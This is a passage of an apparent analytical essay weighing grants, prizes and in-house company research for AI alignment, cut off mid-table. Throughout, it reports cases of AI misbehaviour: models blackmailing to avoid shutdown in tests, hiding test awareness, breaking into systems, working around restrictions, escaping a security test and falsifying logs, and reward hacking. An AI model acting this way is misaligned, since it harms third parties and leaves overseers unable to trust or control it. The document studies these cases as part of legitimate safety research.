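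Grantees can publish early without helping a rival take their reward, whereas a prize contestant has a reason to keep a promising method secret until the judges decide. But how open grantees are depends on who gives the grant and on what terms. Howell and her colleagues linked funding records from 22 universities to later careers and found that researchers who lost federal money published less and were twice as likely to be named on a patent. This was partly because they turned to companies for funding, and companies often claim rights over the results.

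If a project fails, a grantmaker has spent its money without getting the result it wanted, while a prize funder keeps its money. The failure is no cheaper for society under a prize, because someone else bears the cost. A grantmaker can require a report on what went wrong, which losing contestants rarely have any reason to write. Such a report might stop another team from repeating the mistake.

### Grants for entry and prizes for success

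A funder can combine grants and prizes by paying most of each team's costs and adding a prize for the winner. This is most useful when teams are cautious. In the earlier example, the prize needed an average payout of $16 million to attract eight teams that wanted to win an average of $2 for every $1 they risked.

Suppose the funder instead pays $800,000 towards each $1 million attempt. Each team then stakes $200,000 and needs to expect $400,000 in winnings. A $3.9 million prize is enough to attract eight capable teams, with the same 83% chance of a solution. The grants cost $6.4 million and the prize pays out $3.2 million on average, for a total of about $9.6 million instead of $16 million.

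Hopeless teams would still lose $200,000 each, so they should stay out unless they can keep the grant without doing the work. Paying only after teams show evidence of work, as the Alignment Project does, would make that harder. The judge also has to be as reliable as an ordinary prize's judge, or hopeless teams will enter anyway.

Another design begins with a cheap contest and gives grants to those who do well. The contest lets unknown people show what they can do in a few days or weeks, and the grant pays for work they could not finance themselves. DARPA's payments to the finalists in its AI Cyber Challenge worked in a similar way. The grantmaker still has to judge who is promising, but can do so from a sample of real work.

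In the energy programme, almost 40% of the firms that won a first grant never applied for the larger second one, and firms that had raised venture capital were especially likely not to apply. Howell blames the rules, which barred firms from changing their business strategy or being mostly owned by investors. An alignment funder could also lose its best teams after the first stage if AI companies hired them. It could keep more of them by deciding quickly on second grants and letting teams change their plans as they learn.

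## What can an in-house alignment team do that outsiders cannot?

Researchers who leave a grant-funded group for an AI company usually get a higher salary and access to models that nobody outside has seen. The earlier worked example assumed that such access doubles a team's chance of success, from 20% to 40%, but nobody has measured the real effect. The closest thing to a test is an exercise that Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams had the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, as a customer can, and it failed. Four teams are too few to show how much the access helped, and a planted objective may be easier to find than one that arises by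 accident.

### Weights and unreleased models

Someone with a model's weights can record and change its internal activity while it runs. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes a case where this mattered. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, which is called evaluation awareness, and it behaved well to pass them. An outsider who could only read the model's answers would have seen only the 0% rate, but Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of internal activity linked to this recognition and subtracted it while the model ran, which raised the rate to about 8%. The subtraction only partly removed the model's evaluation awareness, so the true rate may have been higher.

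In-house teams can also examine a model's internal activity before its release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a tool that Anthropic used in this way on Claude Opus 4.6. One copy of the model describes a piece of internal activity in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstructions, which pushes the descriptions to be informative. The tool revealed cases where the model was treating a situation as a test without mentioning it.

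An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and Anthropic reports that the tool also helped its researchers find the training data responsible. To do that, they needed access to both the unreleased model's weights and its training data.

### Computing power

An in-house team can run dozens of training experiments on a large unreleased model, which few outside groups could afford even if a company gave them the model. In 2026, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 do alignment research on an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best one closed 65% of the gap between the early version's test scores and perfect scores, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Anthropic did not check whether the improvement would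 last through extensive training on other tasks.

The same project also compared Claude with six experienced safety researchers, using Gemma 2 2B, a small model that Google lets anyone download. Claude's methods closed an average of 85% of the gap on tests of deception, compared with 20% for the methods the researchers proposed. But Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run and saw the result of each, while the researchers had up to eight hours and could not test and revise their ideas. The result therefore reflects the value of repeated experiments more than who is the better researcher. Outsiders can repeat this part of the work because Anthropic has released the software and the model is small.

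A company with enough computing power may also be able to do in-house some of the work it once paid for with prizes. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company met its goal of having an in-house method match everything its bug bounty participants could collectively find wrong with certain safeguards.

### Training data and incidents

Companies also hold the records of what their models have done. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and later widened the search to about 481 million. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the company found no further cases as serious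 as the four.

Anthropic's researchers then looked for the cause of one fault, the models' tendency to explain away evidence that their targets were real. They checked training data going back to the Claude 4 models and found no single cause, but adding more alignment exercises to the training reduced the fault. No outsider could have checked that data or changed the training without the company's help.

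Insiders can still misread what they find. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. Its researchers later re-ran parts of the most serious incident with clearer evidence that the targets were real. The model, Claude Mythos 5, mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote.

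It also found the fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. The insiders already had the records, but only an outside investigation led them to notice that their first search had missed some.

### Changing the next training run

An outside team that invents a better training method has to persuade a company to use it, while an in-house team can try its own on the company's next model. One example began in 2025, when Anthropic reported that models from across the industry sometimes took harmful actions in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude did this and how to stop it in a way that would carry over to other situations.

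Anthropic's researchers considered three possible reasons why Claude 4 resorted to blackmail in test scenarios: the safety training had rewarded the wrong behaviour, another part of training was to blame, or the safety training had left gaps. They concluded that gaps were largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, but in the blackmail scenarios the model was acting on its own with software tools. With little training for that, it seems to have fallen back on patterns in the text it first learned from, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

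The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in scenarios much like the tests. The average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. They then trained on examples in which the model also reasoned about its values, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this material, it fell to about 1%.

A quite different set of examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice, reached a similar rate with one twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment. In a separate experiment, the researchers used fictional stories about well-behaved AI and documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Improvements from this kind of training also survived a later stage of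 training by trial and error.

Anthropic has applied these techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the original tests. That result is impressive, but the tests cover only a few kinds of situation, and Sonnet 4.5's 0% shows that a perfect score can be misleading. Anthropic also changed other parts of its training over the same period, so these techniques may not fully explain the result.

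An outsider could probably have discovered the main idea, that teaching reasons works better than teaching actions alone. Stories and advice are easy to generate, and a researcher can train an open model on them. Diagnosing the cause would have been much harder for an outsider, because it required knowing what was in Claude 4's safety training. No outsider could have used the method to train Opus 4.5.

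A prize for reducing the blackmail rate might also have rewarded the wrong method. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike those scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5.

### Know-how that nobody has written down

Kutasov and colleagues warn that they developed their methods around Anthropic's own training systems and tests, and that undocumented details may matter when other organisations use them. Even one of the steps they did document made a large difference. To make the advice examples, Claude wrote a scenario, improved it, drafted an answer and then rewrote the answer to fit the constitution better. Leaving out the rewriting of the answer raised the misbehaviour rate to 19%, while leaving out the improvement of the scenario raised it only to 2%, which could have been chance.

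An outsider working from a brief description of a method could easily skip a necessary step and conclude that the idea did not work, whereas people inside the company can ask a colleague. Prizes have this problem because contestants do not know the company's tricks, and the company may struggle to reproduce the winner's.

### Freedom to change direction

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed mainly to explain fully how neural networks work, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has shifted towards research that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in writing and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its cause, partly because models may be revealing less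 in their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

A company can change its in-house team's research goal just by reassigning staff, but a donor can't easily change the goal of a prize. If a donor had promised a large prize a few years ago for the first full explanation of how a language model works, the prize would still reward that older goal today. Changing the rules would be unfair to teams that had already spent money on it, and would make people less willing to trust the donor's next promise. Some grants also let researchers change direction, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's did.

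It is less clear whether the change of direction was right. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change, which Nanda and colleagues announced in December 2025, so two leading company teams have moved away from the same goal. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the goal may be much closer than people feared. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, and thinks researchers misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily. In an early image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% of them were after ordinary improvements to the design.

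Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and finding interpretable neurons in an image model does not fully explain a language model. But if the argument is right, a fixed prize would have kept some people working on a promising problem while the companies turned to other problems. Flexibility is most valuable when managers have good judgement, and it also lets them disband a team entirely.

### Work that needed no special access

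Some important findings have come from people without any of these advantages. Betley and colleagues (2025) took OpenAI's GPT-4o and trained it further on computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious advice and asserted that AI should enslave humans, even in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. They did not need GPT-4o's weights, because OpenAI sold a service that let customers train the model on their own examples. They also found the same effect in a model anyone could download.

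OpenAI's own researchers then investigated the cause. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) explains how they compared a model's internal activity before and after the harmful training and picked out the features that had changed most. They needed the model's weights to do this, whereas the original discovery mainly required somebody to try an odd experiment, which a large research budget does little to help with.

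Outside companies also work on tools for looking inside models. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes detectors for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The researchers found an internal signal that accompanies the cheating and trained simple detectors to spot it. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result. The detectors are only useful to someone who can read a model's internal activity, so an AI company would have to install them on its own models.

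### Who publishes what

Counts of published papers give a rough idea of what company teams have worked on. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to one topic.

| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
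| Explaining the inner workings of models | 19 |
| Reliable behaviour on unusual inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Deliberately misaligned models for study | 1 |
| Safety of several AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 |

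These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting research on deliberately misaligned models, interacting AI systems and safety by design unless outsiders funded it. They were too pessimistic about deliberately misaligned models, since Anthropic published its hidden-objective exercise the following year. The count also leaves out unpublished work, which may be a large part of what in-house teams do.

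A newer study, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026), compares companies with universities. It identified 1,178 papers on risk and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. An earlier version (2025) counted 438 safety papers from the universities and 255 from the companies, after adjusting for authorship. Safety made up about 20% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 14% of the universities'.

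The companies' safety papers were mostly about alignment and testing. They published little on risks that appear after a model's release, and hardly anything on AI agents that act on their own. Anthropic's recent work on blackmail and break-ins suggests that at least one company has since done more research on agents.

Comparisons between individual companies are weaker. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses titles to classify publications on the three companies' own websites, and concludes that someone judging OpenAI and Anthropic on recent output alone might rank them equally. But it gives a short blog post the same weight as a major research project, which the author considers the comparison's biggest fault. None of the counts measures the quality of the research.

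### How far can outsiders close the gap?

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make up for much of outsiders' lack of access to companies' private weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released versions of their tool for popular open models, along with the code to train new ones. Anthropic has also published a way to recreate the hidden-objective exercise on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The method trains the model on invented documents describing 52 biases, and the resulting hidden objective is hard to find by questioning alone. Outside teams can therefore practise finding hidden objectives with much the same tools as Anthropic's staff.

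Outsiders can use an open model to discover a general method, but they cannot use it to check whether the model a company is about to release, such as the next Claude or GPT, has a particular fault. The open model may respond differently to the same training, and its developer may not have published its training data.

Companies also publish some useful records, though they choose what to include. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* links to a dataset for independent research on how people use Claude, and the company released the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident.

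Fellowships put outsiders in contact with company researchers, which probably helps them pick up unwritten know-how. In the Anthropic Fellows programme, a project led by Kola Ayonrinde improved a technique for reading the concepts inside a model. The original technique averages over many positions in a text, some of which mostly add noise (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). The new version sorts the model's internal activity into groups and largely discards those that give poor readings. It also uses an improvement from another published method, and the code is public. In another project, a fellow, Anthropic staff and researchers at two outside organisations studied models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*). Fellowships can therefore produce real research, but the company decides whom to admit.

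A few outside groups now get deeper access. After the break-ins, METR signed an agreement with Anthropic for an eight-week investigation, which the two can extend. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes going further, with independent evaluators who work inside a company and test its safety claims. OpenAI has agreed to a first pilot.

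Working on site does not guarantee full access. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henry (2026) reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the safety groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, but they could not question the main model involved. OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not either. The agents had also tried to falsify their records, and METR found successful small-scale changes in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. According to Henry, the published reports give no sign that anyone examined the model's internal activity.

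These arrangements work for a handful of trusted groups, but no company is likely to give hundreds of contestants the weights of its newest model. A prize funder could instead run a first round on open models and negotiate supervised access for a few finalists. The company would have to agree before the contest began, or the finalists would face the hold-up problem.

### OpenAI's view of the division of labour

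When it announced its grant to the Alignment Project, OpenAI said companies are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, and safety work closely tied to building and releasing models. It wants outsiders to explore conceptual and theoretical ideas, including ones that do not fit any company's plans, and says that in many kinds of inquiry "labs do not retain a comparative advantage". It mentions fields such as computational complexity, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography. OpenAI particularly values outside research that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working as models improved.

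This division makes sense for theory, where a company's computers and records help little. But it leaves out experiments like the one that revealed emergent misalignment, which outsiders ran using a paid service and an open model. It also gives outsiders much of the conceptual work that is hardest to specify for a prize. An experimental problem on an open model would usually suit a prize better, since anyone could enter and the judges could run the winning method themselves.

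## Does commercial pressure bend in-house research, and would a prize escape it?

The managers of an AI company choose which questions its alignment team studies, control what the team may publish, and decide whether a worrying result will delay a product. They also need the product to sell, which could affect any of these decisions, and outsiders rarely see how managers make them. Medicine offers better evidence, because drug companies have tested their own products for decades while researchers with less at stake ran similar studies.

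### Evidence from drug trials

Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. The papers compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that others had paid for (*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, 2017).

| Feature of the study | Industry-sponsored compared with other studies (risk ratio) | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
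|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |

A ratio of 1 would mean sponsorship made no difference. If half of the independent studies found a product effective, a ratio of 1.27 implies that about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions. The figure for harms is too uncertain to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

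The sponsored studies assigned patients to treatments as properly as the others did, and were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who is getting which treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often. Medical Xpress (2017) lists several ways a sponsor can influence a study without breaking the usual rules, including how it frames the question, which results it reports and how it words the conclusion. For example, a company could compare its drug with too small a dose of a rival's and do everything else correctly.

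Greater openness does not seem to have solved the problem. When an earlier edition of the review came out, Joel Lexchin, one of the reviewers, told the medical journal CMAJ that a decade of reforms, including public trial registers and disclosure of raw data, had made no difference. Companies probably pay for trials mainly of products they already expect to work, which may explain some of the gap without any bias, but Lundh and colleagues conclude that there is an industry bias.

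The closest equivalent in AI is a company's safety assessment of its own model. The company picks the tests, interprets the scores and benefits from a reassuring answer. It also has more freedom than a drug company, which usually has to tell a regulator in advance what its trial will measure. The bias could therefore be larger in AI than in medicine.

Much other alignment research is less like a drug trial. Anthropic's researchers showed that models would blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario, and the finding brought them attention even though it did not help sell those models. Alignment researchers can build careers on unfavorable findings, while managers of drug trials usually cannot. The Cochrane ratios are therefore a reason to distrust a company's verdict on its own product, but they do not measure bias across the whole field.

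### Which questions companies study

Companies published few papers on risks that appear after a model's release. Managers may be avoiding awkward subjects, but there are simpler explanations, such as companies keeping that work private. Anthropic's interpretability team now favours research that will help within 18 months, perhaps because of the company's release schedule or a sincere belief that dangerous models will arrive soon. Managers can also limit what researchers study by withholding resources, as OpenAI did when it failed to deliver the computing power it had promised its alignment team.

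Anthropic's assessment of whether its models could automate research is a clearer example. METR (2026), the independent evaluation group, reviewed the relevant part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

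METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. The miscounted answer and the narrow question both favoured Anthropic. Neither shows that anyone intended to mislead, but the Cochrane review suggests that intent may not matter much, because a study can favour its sponsor even when it passes the standard checks.

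### What companies publish

In August 2026 Anthropic published its second Risk Report, on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. In it, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the report's internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

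Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Agreement on these grounds will not last if the models keep improving.

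The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to leave them out, since a detailed account of how monitoring fails could help someone evade it. Even so, careful readers of the public version would have been too confident in the monitoring and had no way of knowing it.

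Anthropic has nevertheless published a lot that makes it look bad. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company also disclosed that it had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and that agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions. A security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlights an eleven-month gap, unnoticed by Anthropic at the time, in the filters against chemical and biological weapons.

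In September Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described the four break-ins by Claude models. In October Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some US government agency sites. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

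One of those actions was a false tip about unsolved murders, which a Claude model submitted to a Philadelphia police website in July. Fortune and The Business Times covered the case, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The company published the embarrassing finding, but it chose when to do so.

All this is hard to reconcile with a policy of hiding bad news. However, some of the facts would probably have come out anyway, because the owners of the affected systems had to know about the break-ins. Outsiders also can't count the findings a company has withheld.

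Companies also choose how to describe what they disclose. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who investigates AI companies, about a letter Anthropic sent to Congress. The letter said the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins to poor operational security and to two alignment problems: the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The letter resembles the sponsored drug studies whose conclusions were more favorable than their results.

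### Whether bad news delays a product

Worrying findings do sometimes delay a release. OpenAI delayed a model because of safety concerns, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei lists the delay of its Mythos model among the steps that he says cost the company a lot of money and made AI safer. These cases don't show how often a worrying finding should have delayed a release but didn't.

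Two people who resigned in 2026 think the companies are moving too fast. Jacob Coxon trained new models at OpenAI and then Anthropic for three years before leaving in September. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon's criticism of the companies' safety work was that it was too weak for the pressure it was under, not that it was fake. Coxon also said that researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

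Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. He was speaking for himself, not the company. He kept his job, which suggests that Anthropic gives its senior researchers considerable freedom to speak.

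David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in October bears more directly on the link between safety findings and releases. He led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic, Robinson said that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and that he wanted AI companies to work with the rigour of nuclear plants. He also objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing a model, looking for problems and then fixing them, which he said "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

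OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, and the delayed release partly supports this. But Robinson's point was that the failures grow as the models become more capable, and a company can keep improving its safeguards and still fall behind.

Two resignations are weak evidence about companies with thousands of employees. Unhappy employees are more likely to leave a company and criticise it, but those who stay could lose salary and shares by speaking out. Coxon and Robinson both complained mainly about speed, which suggests that commercial pressure affects what managers do with research more than what researchers find.

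The rules for stopping have also become looser. Calvin's list includes the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility may lead to better decisions, but it removes a fixed rule's protection against last-minute pressure.

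Anthropic also sets its own warning thresholds, and it revised the one for automated AI research between its February and August reports. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the early warning threshold that applied at the time, and in a case this close, the result may depend on who judges it.

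### The company's own reasons to want control

Companies have commercial reasons to do good alignment research. Few customers would let an AI agent near their accounts if it might break into someone else's computers, and a scandal could bring lawsuits and new regulation. Amodei goes further in the reply to Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces, describing a "race to the top" in which a responsible company at the frontier raises the standard for the whole industry. To show that Anthropic makes real sacrifices, he cites its support for a California safety law, its strict filters against biological weapons and a gift of 5% in stock to a public benefit fund.

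Mowshowitz accepts that these steps had downsides, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them. Amodei's strategy also depends on staying at the frontier. This makes commercial pressure hard to recognise from inside the company, because a manager who believes in the strategy can sincerely think a delay is bad for safety if a less careful competitor might take the lead.

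A company has less reason than the public to want a fault fixed when other people would bear most of the harm. Suppose a fault in a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and fixing it would delay the release at a cost of $500 million. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the delay is worthwhile for society. But if the company would pay for only a fifth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, its own expected loss is $200 million, and it does better by releasing the model without the fix.

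The gap is smallest for faults that annoy customers every day and largest for rare, disastrous ones, such as a fault that would appear once in a million uses and hurt people who never bought the product.

### How independent would a prize be?

A prize removes research from the control of a company's managers, but a contestant who could win $10 million for a method wants it to look effective, much as a drug company wants its drug to. Contestants, too, can pick flattering tests and leave out failures. The funder's protection comes from a judge who tests the method separately, and a funder could hire such a judge to check in-house research without offering a prize.

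Whether a prize escapes commercial pressure depends heavily on what it rewards. Unlike a prize for the best-behaved model, a prize for finding faults in other people's models pays contestants to report bad news. A salaried researcher who finds a serious fault the week before a launch, by contrast, may upset colleagues. This is the strongest argument that a prize could escape commercial pressure, but it holds only if the sponsor, the judges and the company that owns the model all let the prize work as intended.

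Sponsors may have more at stake than the prize money. A donor with $200 million in AI company shares would lose $20 million if a winning entry lowered their price by 10%, twice the value of a $10 million prize. The donor could protect those shares without interfering with the judging, by sponsoring a contest on an interesting but harmless question. Nobody would notice which questions the donor had passed over.

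Contestants may also hope to work for the companies. In the earlier worked example, each of the eight three-person teams could expect to win about $1 million on average. That is about $350,000 per person, less than a senior researcher at an AI company usually earns in a year. A contestant who wants such a job may hesitate to embarrass a likely employer, although a spectacular finding could also lead to an offer. If the company hires the winners, the public may lose some of its few independent critics.

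### Judges from a small community

The dispute over METR shows how hard it is to find judges without ties to the companies. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators such as METR access similar to an employee's, and compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can take away whatever authority it has.

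Gyges also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks the same standard would probably disqualify METR.

METR's record is better than one would expect from this argument. Its reviewers called the evidence in one Anthropic report inadequate, caught a counting mistake that favoured the company, and said publicly that a warning threshold might have been crossed. People with social ties to a company can evidently criticise it strongly. But in all three reviews the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, and outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers with weaker ties would have done the same.

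A prize funder would have to choose judges from much the same group, because few other people understand the work. Applying the accountants' standard strictly might leave almost nobody eligible. The funder could recruit some judges from neighbouring subjects such as cryptography or statistics, publish every judge's shareholdings and past employers, and hide contestants' names from the judges. It could also run contests that depend less on judges' opinions, such as finding a planted fault, where a judge's friendships hardly matter.

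### Tests that need the company's permission

If a prize concerns the newest models, a company can influence the result by deciding who may test its model and what they may say about it, even if it has no part in the judging. METR (2026), for example, reports that it tested Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, so it did not depend on Anthropic for a fee, but it still depended on Anthropic for the model and most of the information.

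| METR's work in 2026 | What Anthropic provided | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| September: tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview, and 10 working days with the model | Review and edit METR's draft, with METR approving the final version |
| October: review of misalignment risk | The internal Risk Report | Redact any part or veto publication |
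| November: review of automated research | A private Risk Report and extensive other data | Redact non-public information, with METR free to disclose that it had |

In October Anthropic made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change any conclusions during its review. But the right to veto can influence reviewers even if the company never uses it, because they know that a damaging enough report might not be published. The November terms are much better, because a company can legitimately protect security details and METR could tell the public if something important was missing.

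A prize contest would need terms at least as good as November's, signed before anyone enters so that contestants don't face the hold-up problem. Covering several companies at once might help, because a company that refused would stand out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an assessment of the AI agents they use internally. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

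Contests on open-weight models avoid the need for permission, but their results may not carry over to a company's newest model.

### Prizes endowed by company staff

Researchers might worry less about taking money from company staff if the staff endowed a prize run by outside judges, but Delaney does not expect the worry to disappear. That seems right. Outside judges would stop a donor from rewarding a friend or punishing a critic, but the donor could still choose the question, and the donor's wealth would still depend on the company's share price.

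Delaney also proposes that a prize could exclude work done inside frontier companies, since cash is likely to motivate academics and nonprofit researchers more. This would keep employees' donations from flowing back to their colleagues. Excluding company researchers makes sense for a prize meant to produce independent criticism, but they have the best access to the models, so a funder that mainly wanted the best method might prefer to let them compete.

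The publicity that makes a prize attractive can also make it less independent. Delaney imagines, not entirely seriously, a $1 billion "Amodei-Altman Alignment Award", named after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. Famous names would draw entrants, but a company could cite the award when someone questioned its safety record. The judges would also find it awkward to give the award to a team that had just shown that a sponsor's model was dangerous.

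The donors could deal with much of this by giving the money irrevocably to a separate foundation, which would sell the shares and choose the questions and judges. Employees who wanted to influence the research would find these terms unattractive, so a donor's willingness to accept them is useful evidence of their motives. The foundation would still need the companies' permission to test their newest models. Donors who remain senior employees could help by persuading their employers to sign an access agreement before the contest opens.

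A commenter on Delaney's post proposes a 20-year, $1 billion prize scheme that would depend less on any one panel of judges. Ten successive juries, one a year, would look back on each of ten years, and each jury would award $10 million to whoever had done most to make the year under review go well. A company would find it much harder to win over ten juries than one, and judges looking back after a decade would know which warnings had proved correct. But researchers could not predict what a jury ten years away would value, and the commenter admits that nearly everything would depend on who chose the juries.

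## What happened when prizes were tried on alignment?

At least eight small contests on alignment or closely related questions have been held since 2017. The five with published totals paid out a combined $864,000, less than 1% of what Coefficient Giving's technical safety team granted in 2025. None produced a solution to an open alignment problem, though the organisers were seldom seeking one. They mostly got partial ideas, test sets, arguments, publicity and introductions to people they might hire.

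| Contest | What the organisers wanted | Money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–2019 | New ideas about alignment | $60,000 paid | About 100 entries in four rounds; 17 prizes |
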